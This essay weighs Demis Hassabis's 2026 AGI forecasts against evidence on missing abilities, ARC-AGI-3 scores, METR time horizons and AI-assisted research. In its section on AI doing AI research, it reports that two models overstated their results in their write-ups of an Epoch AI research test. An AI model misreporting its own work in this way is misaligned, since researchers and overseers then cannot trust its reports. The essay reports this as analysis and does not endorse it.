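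Hassabis's forecast in 2025 is unclear. According to 程, he had long said that AGI was at least five to ten years away, and shortened this to three to five years only in early 2026. An undated Tech Defused piece also reports a forecast of five to ten years. But five to ten years from 2025 starts in 2030, and at Davos he accepted that he had given even odds of AGI by about then. Taken literally, these forecasts imply he thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive before his own range began. He may have used "five to ten years" as a comfortable phrase for audiences and "50% by the end of the decade" when pressed for odds.

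Whether and when the date moved depends on which version is used. On the five-to-ten-year version, the middle of Hassabis's forecast moved from about 2033 to about 2030 in the months around the start of 2026, while on the Davos version it did not move. Kanchwala calls the exact trajectory disputed because outlets have reported different figures, including longer windows at Davos and at the India AI Impact Summit in February. For Davos, at least, the transcript shows that Hassabis stood by his forecast.

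In May 2026, "three to five years" and "2030, plus or minus a year" were the same forecast, since three years from then was the spring of 2029 and five years was the spring of 2031. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, merges the two phrases, reporting that Hassabis told the Stanford audience "three to five years, with an error of no more than a year". The transcript contains no such sentence.

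In May, Hassabis told Axios that 2029 had become a possibility, which Axios attributed to his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He said the labs were seeing "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive, though the systems were not yet improving on their own. In January he had said that progress could speed up if AI systems became able to improve themselves without people involved. The two-to-five-year range appears in *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, The AI Corner's summary of his Semafor interview. If the summary is accurate, by the middle of the year he already thought 2028 was possible, which makes the October figure a smaller change.

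The July essay is vaguer than Hassabis's spoken forecasts. He wrote that AGI was "probably" a few short years away and gave no date. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), published the same day as the essay, quoted the phrase as its bottom line. Because the essay asks governments to act, it might have been the place for a precise forecast with probabilities.

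The clear change came in October. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) notes that Ben Cohen interviewed Hassabis for a Wall Street Journal profile tied to a magazine award. "It's soon," Hassabis said, and "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Part of the change from three-to-five years to two-to-three is only the passage of time, but the rest is a real revision. Compared with a window from mid-2029 to mid-2031, the early edge moved about eight months earlier and the late edge about twenty, so 2029, the early case at Stanford, had become the late case by October.

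News reports of the interview do not name a result that persuaded him. 澎湃新闻 points to Isomorphic Labs as one basis for the new estimate, but good results in drug design would be odd evidence that AI will soon do everything a brain can. In April he called computing power the biggest bottleneck, and the reports do not make clear whether he thinks it has eased.

### What he knows and what he stands to gain

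The usual reason for giving Hassabis's date extra weight is that he has seen models and experiments that the public has not. But he told the Stanford audience that everyone could use pretty much what the frontier labs had, "with a delay of just a few months", according to the transcript from Stanford Graduate School of Business. A few months' head start helps much more with predicting the next model than with predicting the state of the field four years out. He probably has a bigger advantage in knowing how much computing power Google has ordered and which research it is funding, since those plans run for years.

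However, his employer gains if people believe that AGI is near. The belief helps an AI company recruit researchers, sell products and justify its spending on data centres. Blizine describes AGI as a "somewhat vaporous talking point" that companies have used to justify making engineers work 60-hour weeks. The August letters from Pichai and Hassabis combine the announcement that AGI was close at hand with the Gemini app's 950 million monthly users and the claim that Google has "all the ingredients to lead from here". 澎湃新闻 reports that Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, the month of the Stanford talk.

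Hassabis voiced suspicion at Stanford about his peers' motives, but the same suspicion applies to anyone who leads an AI company, including him. He gave listeners no way to distinguish his own forecast from theirs.

However, the wish to raise money doesn't explain his particular date well, because he could have excited investors more with an earlier one, as rivals were doing. At Davos he sat beside Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who was defending a forecast of 2026 or 2027, and explained why he expected AGI later. He pointed out that a computer can check code and mathematics quickly, while a new chemical compound may need an experiment. He has also tied his forecast to an unusually strict definition of AGI, which makes it easier for others to say he was wrong.

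He also admits to another motive, the wish for more urgency that lay behind the foothills line. He complained to Axios that his economist friends were still not taking AGI seriously enough. An earlier date can create urgency just as a dramatic phrase can. There is no evidence that he gave an earlier date than he believes, and he gave much the same date to several audiences, but it remains possible.

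The October revision came after Hassabis had handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind. One could argue that he was freer to speak without a product line to defend, but also that he was further from the daily work and that his new job consisted largely of talking about AGI. The timing fits both accounts, so it does little to settle how far to trust him.

### Whether his consistency counts in his favour

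In 2010 Hassabis and Legg thought AGI was about twenty years off, and sixteen years later Hassabis thought it was about four years off. The horizon shrank at the rate it should have, unlike in the old joke that AGI is always twenty years away. They made the original estimate when, as he recalls, almost nobody was working on AI and most people considered it a dead end. They also made it before Google bought DeepMind, so Google's interests cannot have produced it. For most of this period, Hassabis did not move his date with each new product, as forecasters who follow fashion tend to do.

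A forecast date can also last because the forecaster is attached to it. Psychologists call this anchoring. Once people have a number in mind, they adjust it too little when new evidence comes in. Hassabis founded his company in 2010 on a plan of about 20 years, so 2030 is when the plan ends, and it is also a round number. He also had an incentive to choose a date within reach, because he was asking investors for money.

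His own account of how AI developed gives some support to the anchoring worry. At Stanford he said that, given a magic wand, he would have built AGI slowly in a shared research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that it would then have arrived "maybe 10 years later". Instead, chatbots set off a commercial race that he called perhaps the most ferocious competition ever. If the race saved ten years, and the 2010 estimate did not assume one, then the forecast date should have become much earlier once the race began, but it stayed at about 2030. Something else may have gone more slowly than he expected, by about the same amount, or Legg's extrapolation of computing power may have already allowed for heavy spending. If neither is true, Hassabis kept the date and adjusted his explanation to fit it.

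Legg's old posts could help decide between these explanations, because they would show what the two men assumed about spending and what they expected to see along the way. A forecast would deserve much more trust if its intermediate steps had proved correct than if its date simply hadn't arrived yet.

In October Hassabis dropped the 2030 date, and he now expects AGI in late 2028 or 2029. The change counts against the idea that he was fixed on 2030, but it also weakens the argument from consistency, because 2030 is the date he had given for sixteen years.

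## The abilities he says are still missing

Hassabis gave his reasons for expecting AGI soon in only a few sentences at Stanford. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. Present AI methods keep improving.
2. In 2026, agents and tool use became useful in people's work.
3. The labs know which abilities are still missing.
4. The leading labs are working on those abilities.
5. Therefore AGI is only a few years away.

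Premises 3 and 4 come from one remark in the conversation that McDowell introduced, where Hassabis said that "we can see what extra things are needed". He did not list these things there, but in other interviews he has named continual learning, long-term memory, consistency, an understanding of the physical world, and the ability to form original hypotheses. He had sounded less sure at Davos four months earlier, where he said that "there may be one or two missing ingredients", according to the World Economic Forum transcript.

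The two remarks are compatible, because knowing which ability is missing is different from knowing how to build it. But the argument works only if the labs close the gaps within a few years, and that is not one of its four premises. How likely they are to do so depends on the gap.

### Continual learning

A language model usually stops learning when its training ends. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, that store what the model has learned. The developer then normally freezes the weights and gives every user the same copy. If a user corrects the model, it can use the correction for the rest of the conversation because the text is still in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. But the correction doesn't change the weights, so the next user gets the same mistake.

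An obvious remedy is to keep training the model on whatever it meets at work. The difficulty is that each weight helps to store many things at once, so a change that adds a new skill can damage old ones. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. Hassabis himself was a co-author of a 2017 DeepMind paper on it, which proposed a method called elastic weight consolidation. When a network that has learned task A goes on to learn task B, the method minimises

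loss on B + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight and θᵢ* is its value after task A. Fᵢ estimates how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old skill. The network can freely change weights that task A hardly uses, but is penalized for changing the important ones. This let a single network learn several Atari games one after another. However, the more skills it protects, the less its weights can change to learn the next one.

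In SEAL, a 2025 method from MIT, a language model reads a passage, writes notes on what follows from it, and updates its weights by training on those notes. It then answers questions without seeing the passage, and reinforcement learning favours the kinds of notes that lead to correct answers. The model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But when the researchers gave it one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones, a problem that researchers had described in much smaller models in 1989.

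### Long-term memory

Long-term memory is the ability to keep information and find it again later. It overlaps with continual learning but is easier to supply from outside the system. For example, a diary of piano lessons helps a person remember what they were taught, but they still have to practice to play better.

Most agents use something like the diary. The software around the model saves notes and past conversations in an external store, searches the store when a new task begins, and puts what it finds into the context window. The model's weights don't change. Developers have also made the context window much longer, so a model can read a whole project at once.

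Hassabis thinks agents need more than a longer context window. In a June 2026 interview, which the Chinese portal 新浪网 reposted as *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), he said that they also need memory, consolidation and a way not to forget. Consolidation is a term from neuroscience, his old field, for the process in which the brain replays recent experiences, especially during sleep, and gradually turns some of them into lasting knowledge. DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, did a crude version of this by storing past moments of play and training on random samples of them. A general agent would have to choose which experiences to keep, which is much harder in office work than in a game with a score.

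In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new memories. A set of puzzle games has since provided the clearest evidence of how much memory matters.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that tests how well an agent learns in unfamiliar surroundings. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, launched it in March 2026. Each environment is a turn-based game with no instructions. The player has to try things, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

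The games need no specialist knowledge. Before the launch, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and it reports that people can solve all of the environments. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs, because someone who has understood a game shouldn't have to try every button.

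The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% at the launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, still showed scores that low. The later figures in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, its analysis of GPT-6 Astra, and the results it released on 4 December, which Faisal (2026) describes in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date of score | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
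|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

A harness is the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. Under the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history into a summary. A late-2026 figure just above 70% could be either of two results. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the standard harness, while a team called Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate public contest with 72.56%, using a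 system that can run offline.

The two columns differ largely because of memory. OpenAI noticed the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved long-open problems in mathematics, did badly at simple puzzle games. According to The Decoder, the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and condensed older context, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for everyone to keep the comparison fair.

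Others got large gains by building more software around a model. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 100% is for the public games, which developers can study in advance. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's best-paper prize by giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search by writing code.

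Better memory cannot explain the whole rise, because scores under the standard harness also rose from below 1% to 81.2% in less than eight months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games.

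These results show substantial progress on one missing ability, learning the rules of something new within a single task. They show much less about continual learning. Astra's weights did not change during the games, so unless someone saved its notes, it would have to learn the same game again the next day. The benchmark also lasts only hours, whereas an employee gets better at a job over months. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world.

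### Consistency

Hassabis complains that models have jagged intelligence, meaning that their abilities are inconsistent. This is partly a result of training. A computer can check millions of attempts at code or mathematics, so models get much more practice at these than at tasks that only a person can judge. The problem lasts because a model's weights are fixed. It will keep falling for the same trick question until the developer trains a new version, whereas a person would probably be more careful next time.

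Even a small failure rate per step can make an agent unreliable on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently, and never corrects a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. It would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.9%. In practice, agents detect some of their own errors, and developers try to increase that share by having a model test its work or by comparing answers from several attempts.

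Some of the inconsistency comes from the test setup. Under the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with no reasoning, but only 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at its highest effort. With the provider adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort settings.

Ordinary work is a harder test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models that lead Epoch's own index of general capability. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but the result shows how premise 2 can be true while AGI is still some way off, since an assistant that needs checking can be very useful without being able to do the job alone.

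### World models

A world model is an internal model of how the physical world behaves, which a system uses to predict and plan. The main obstacle to learning one is the training data, because people rarely write down things that everyone learns by handling objects, such as how far a full cup can tilt before it spills. Fixed weights matter less, since a frozen network could in principle contain a good world model.

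Models have learned more from text than Hassabis expected. One explanation he offered at Stanford is that the human testers who rate the models' answers live in the physical world and pass on some of their understanding of it in a "very low bandwidth way". He still doubts that text and code will be enough. 凤凰网's *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”* (2026), an account of his June conversation with a Semafor editor, reports him saying that intelligence must understand the physical world, and that this is why DeepMind puts so much effort into video models. He connected this to his research on the hippocampus, describing human imagination as a kind of physics simulator.

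DeepMind's most direct attempt to build such a simulator is its Genie line. Genie 3, which the company announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can walk around in. It predicts each new frame from the earlier ones and from what the user does. It runs at 24 frames a second and stays consistent for a few minutes, with a visual memory that goes back about one minute. An agent could practise in such a world without breaking anything. But a scene can look right and still show a falling cup landing in the wrong place, and a robot that learned from it would misjudge where to catch a real cup.

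ARC Prize uses "world model" more broadly, to mean any working model of an environment's rules, and by that definition the results are better. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were and the order in which moves had to be made. In a version of the test that let it write programs, it wrote one to find a path through a maze with guards, then added rules for combat and for patrols that move. It also checked the program's predictions against what happened.

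Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result a vindication, but says the key question is how robust the ability is, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. Hassabis's AGI would need to write down exact rules, as Astra did for small artificial worlds, and also draw a rich world, as Genie 3 does without exact rules.

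### Original hypotheses

Hassabis considers coming up with new questions the hardest of the missing abilities. At Davos he called it "much much harder" than solving an existing problem and described it as the highest level of scientific creativity. His Einstein test is meant to detect this ability.

Models are weak at asking worthwhile scientific questions partly because of how developers train them. Developers can reward a model for good answers because a computer can often check them. Nobody has an automatic check for whether a question is worth asking, and scientists may need decades to find out. Researchers also learn which ideas are promising from years of failed ones, and fixed weights probably keep models from learning this way.

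The usual approach is to have a model generate many hypotheses, let other copies criticise and rank them, and send the best to a laboratory. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, works this way. Researchers at Imperial College London asked it how a family of genetic elements had spread across many species of bacteria. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched the explanation the team had reached after years of work but not yet published. The system deserves credit for the hypothesis, but the team had chosen the question, and their earlier papers already contained parts of the answer.

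AI's mathematical work in late 2026 has the same limitation. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Riemann had posed the problem 167 years earlier. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team made a similar distinction in its December results, saying that frontier AI could now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. The foundation is designing its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, around what it calls the invention gap, and hopes to launch it in early 2027. Until then, this ability has no score comparable with those for ARC-AGI-3, so it is hard to say how fast it is improving.

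### Dating a breakthrough that nobody has made

The main objection to Hassabis's argument is that nobody can predict when a breakthrough will happen. Engineers can estimate when a data centre will open because earlier ones show how long each stage takes, but there is no such record for the one or two new ideas that AGI may need. Those ideas might come next year or in 2045, so a margin of "plus or minus a year" is hard to justify. Catastrophic forgetting, for example, has been a known problem for 37 years.

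Each additional missing ability makes the forecast harder to meet. If AGI requires all five by the end of 2030, and the chance of getting each one is independent of the others, an 80% chance for each gives only a 33% chance of all five. To reach the 50% chance that Hassabis has given elsewhere, each would need a chance of about 87%. These numbers are illustrative, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic, because a good solution to continual learning would probably help with memory and consistency too. The odds are also much better if only one or two of the gaps need a new idea.

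Defenders of the date can point out that many laboratories are searching at once, but those searches overlap. The labs hire one another's researchers and build on much the same methods, so they could all be looking in the wrong place. If six labs each had an independent 20% chance of finding a missing idea by 2030, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 74%. Six overlapping searches might raise the odds only as much as two or three independent ones.

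A better reply is that earlier gaps have closed faster than people expected. In January 2025 Hassabis still listed reasoning, long-term memory and planning among the missing abilities. Reasoning was no longer on the list he gave the IISc audience in February 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained people had solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle benchmark that came before the games, but the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24.03%. Announcing that result, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that AGI still needed new ideas. A year later the winning score was 91.25%.

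At Stanford, Hassabis said DQN's slow start at Pong showed that once something works a little, researchers can usually find a way to make it work better. Memory, consistency and world models all work at least a little. Continual learning barely does, and AI may not yet be able to choose research questions at all. A benchmark also covers less than the ability it is meant to measure. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test how agents learn, but models with fixed weights have nearly saturated it.

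Scaling, or using more computing power and data with existing methods, may also close some gaps without a new idea. Hassabis's remark in April that computing power was the biggest bottleneck suggests he expects scaling to help a lot. People disagree most sharply about continual learning. If an agent with a huge context window and excellent notes can do whatever an experienced colleague can, it may not matter that its weights never change, and one of the missing breakthroughs would be unnecessary. The ARC-AGI-3 scores give this view some support. But notes help most with facts and rules that someone can write down, and much of what an expert learns over ten years is hard to put into words.

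The forecast therefore depends most on premise 3, which holds only in a weak sense. The labs know which abilities are missing, and they have methods that are visibly working for memory and consistency, but they have no comparable method for lasting learning or for choosing good questions. AGI by about 2030 remains possible on this evidence, particularly if notes can stand in for learning, but the evidence does not support a margin as narrow as one year.

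## Whether measured progress and other forecasts point to 2030

Nobody can predict when someone will have a new idea, but researchers can measure how fast models are improving and extrapolate the trend to 2030. The trends are steep, and by late 2026 some of the people who extrapolate them expected something like AGI well before 2030. However, the best measurements cover tasks that a computer can grade, and an AGI would also have to do work that a computer can't grade.

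### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models often saturate a benchmark within a year or two, so Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method treats benchmarks like exam questions of different difficulty, and estimates how able each model must be to have earned the scores it did:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores rise as C passes D. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the method can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single benchmark suits both. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

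The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, up 24 points from GPT-5 15 months earlier, or about 19 points a year. Even at the slower rate of 14 points a year, the best model would reach about 225 by the middle of 2030, a further gain of 51 points and roughly twice the gain from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2.

Nobody knows what score an AGI would get, so the index can show how fast AI is improving but not when it will reach AGI. It isn't certain that the pace is steady either. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, but no measure of AI has units like that. Ten points near the top of the index may be a larger or smaller improvement than ten points near the bottom.

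### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of unpublished mathematics problems. Mathematicians wrote its problems to be as hard as research, but each has a definite answer that a computer can check. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that every earlier model had failed. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

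A high score on the benchmark shows that a model can find an answer that someone already knows. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI forecasts, admits that he had expected a larger gap between finding known answers and having new insights. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, so the benchmark was a better guide to real mathematics than he had thought. It is still a poor guide to fields where nobody can check an answer in seconds.

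### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity first do the tasks against the clock. The model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

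chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The even odds of success at that length are an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelancers, and an employee who knows the code would often be quicker.

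METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about one working week, and this time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's January estimates of the doubling time were longer, at about 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days over the whole record, which begins in 2019 (METR, 2026).

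To extrapolate, take a horizon of 40 hours in early September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, and count the 46 months to the middle of 2030. With a doubling time of d months:

horizon in mid-2030 = 40 hours × 2^(46/d)

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | When the horizon reaches one working year | Horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Latest estimate | May 2028 | About 140 working years |
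| 4.3 months | Since 2023 | September 2028 | About 33 working years |
| 6.5 months | Since 2019 | September 2029 | About 3 working years |

A working year here is 2,000 hours. In all three rows, task length reaches a year or more before 2030, which would cover most projects one person takes on. The 140 years in the first row are hard to interpret, since nobody works that long and METR could not time anyone on such a task.

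The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that each doubling is an equally large step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the second assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range mostly in 2023 and 2024, which makes progress in those years look faster than it was. Above 30 minutes, Fithian found a nearly steady relationship between length and difficulty, so the effect doesn't explain the rapid doubling in 2026.

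Errors in the human task times have little effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts a projected date by only about four months.

Whether the tasks resemble other work matters much more. METR's main task set has clear instructions and automatic marking, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Its November update therefore added tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse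 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### AI doing AI research

If models speed up their developers' work, the next models will arrive sooner, and extrapolating from past years will underestimate progress. Researchers call the extreme form of this recursive self-improvement. Two tests from October 2026 seem to give conflicting evidence about how close it is.

The first is a benchmark for research taste, the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests the last two on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model decides what to try next. Every model uses the same coding agent, so being better at programming gives a model no advantage in running experiments. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip,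 or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it could reach their results with less than half the computing. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably more efficient than the experts, but perhaps only slightly. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

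When Sherburn looked at the models' final scores instead, he found no sudden acceleration, and the doubling time was 14.6 months. Both findings can be true because experiments bring diminishing returns. If each doubling of computing adds two points to a score, a model that beats an expert by two points at every budget can match the expert with half the computing, and one that beats the expert by four points needs only a quarter. Small, steady gains in score therefore become large multiples in efficiency. Which measure matters more depends on whether a lab is short of computing power or of good results.

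Epoch AI's test the same month was harder. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they had not seen. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method.

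The results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. TasteVal gives the model a problem and scores how well it chooses experiments, while Epoch's test required a new idea. The human standards were also very different. TasteVal used experts who had a limited budget and a problem they had not chosen. Epoch used a method that had already succeeded and become known, which many researchers' ideas never do. Most human experts would probably also fail to invent that method in a few days. The tests used different models too, so some of the gap may be progress from one model to the next.

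Models also seem to be worse at choosing research than at carrying it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Human preferences are an imperfect standard, since researchers can agree on a bad idea, but Hassabis also thinks choosing what to research is the hardest part of research for AI.

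### Speed-ups inside the labs

Benchmarks give only limited evidence of whether a lab is moving faster. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

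At twice the earlier pace, progress that would have taken until the middle of 2030 would be complete by about September 2028, just before the window of late 2028 to late 2029 that Hassabis gave in October. But the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other labs. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, the same progress would be complete by the middle of 2029.

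Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of that report.

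On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, a second OpenAI post under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), described where agents still fall short. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed without further help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on these agents.

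An assistant that finishes nearly half of such tasks can speed up research a great deal, as long as someone can easily spot the failures, but it can't replace the researcher. OpenAI says in its post that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### How the date could be much later

The futurist Ramez Naam uses these internal figures to argue that AI is much further from doing real work alone than METR's chart suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating METR's data gives 26.7 hours for the best models of early September 2026. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's internal data is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and his estimate from Google's is about nine minutes. When he compares the same models in METR's data and the companies' data,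 the gap narrows to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

The tasks themselves may explain some of this gap. If a fifth of the jobs staff give an agent are impossible or badly described, even a perfect agent could not succeed more than 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon would appear very short. Naam considers this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. The gap is smaller at 50% reliability, where an agent that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours has a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, compared with METR's figure of a week.

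A constant gap wouldn't delay AGI long. If real work lags behind METR's tasks by a factor of 33 but improves just as fast, it is five doublings behind, or about 18 months at the latest rate. So Naam's more important finding is that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend implies. If that continued, the extrapolations to 2030 would be far too optimistic about ordinary work. But four months is a short record, and Naam points out that Anthropic has not released comparable data.

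The benchmark trends themselves may also slow. Labs have recently increased the share of computing they use for reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks a computer can grade. Once that share is large, the computing used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computing. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also expect slower growth in training computing and in the number of researchers, before accounting for any help from AI.

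If progress slowed to one doubling every 12 months from now on, a rate that would have seemed fast a few years ago, METR's horizon would be only about 14 working weeks in mid-2030 and would reach a working year in spring 2032. If the horizon on real work were 33 times shorter, it would reach a working year around 2037. AGI could take longer still if it needs new ideas for continual learning or for choosing good questions.

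The weakness of this argument is that people have predicted a slowdown before, and the trend has sped up instead. Todd says his early 2025 forecasts underestimated the pace of progress partly because he expected it to fall halfway back towards the older trend, which it did not.

### What other forecasters expect

Published forecasts for advanced AI range from 2026 to the next century. Much of the spread arises because forecasters were predicting different things, and some because they answered at different times.

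| Forecaster and sample | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Defended in January 2026 | A model at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields | 2026 or 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, six authors | November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, six authors | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
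| OpenAI, as a company goal | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher working under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 339 experts | Late 2025 | "Rapid" progress, including AI that outdoes any human software engineer and finds cancer cures by itself | 23% by 2030, on average |
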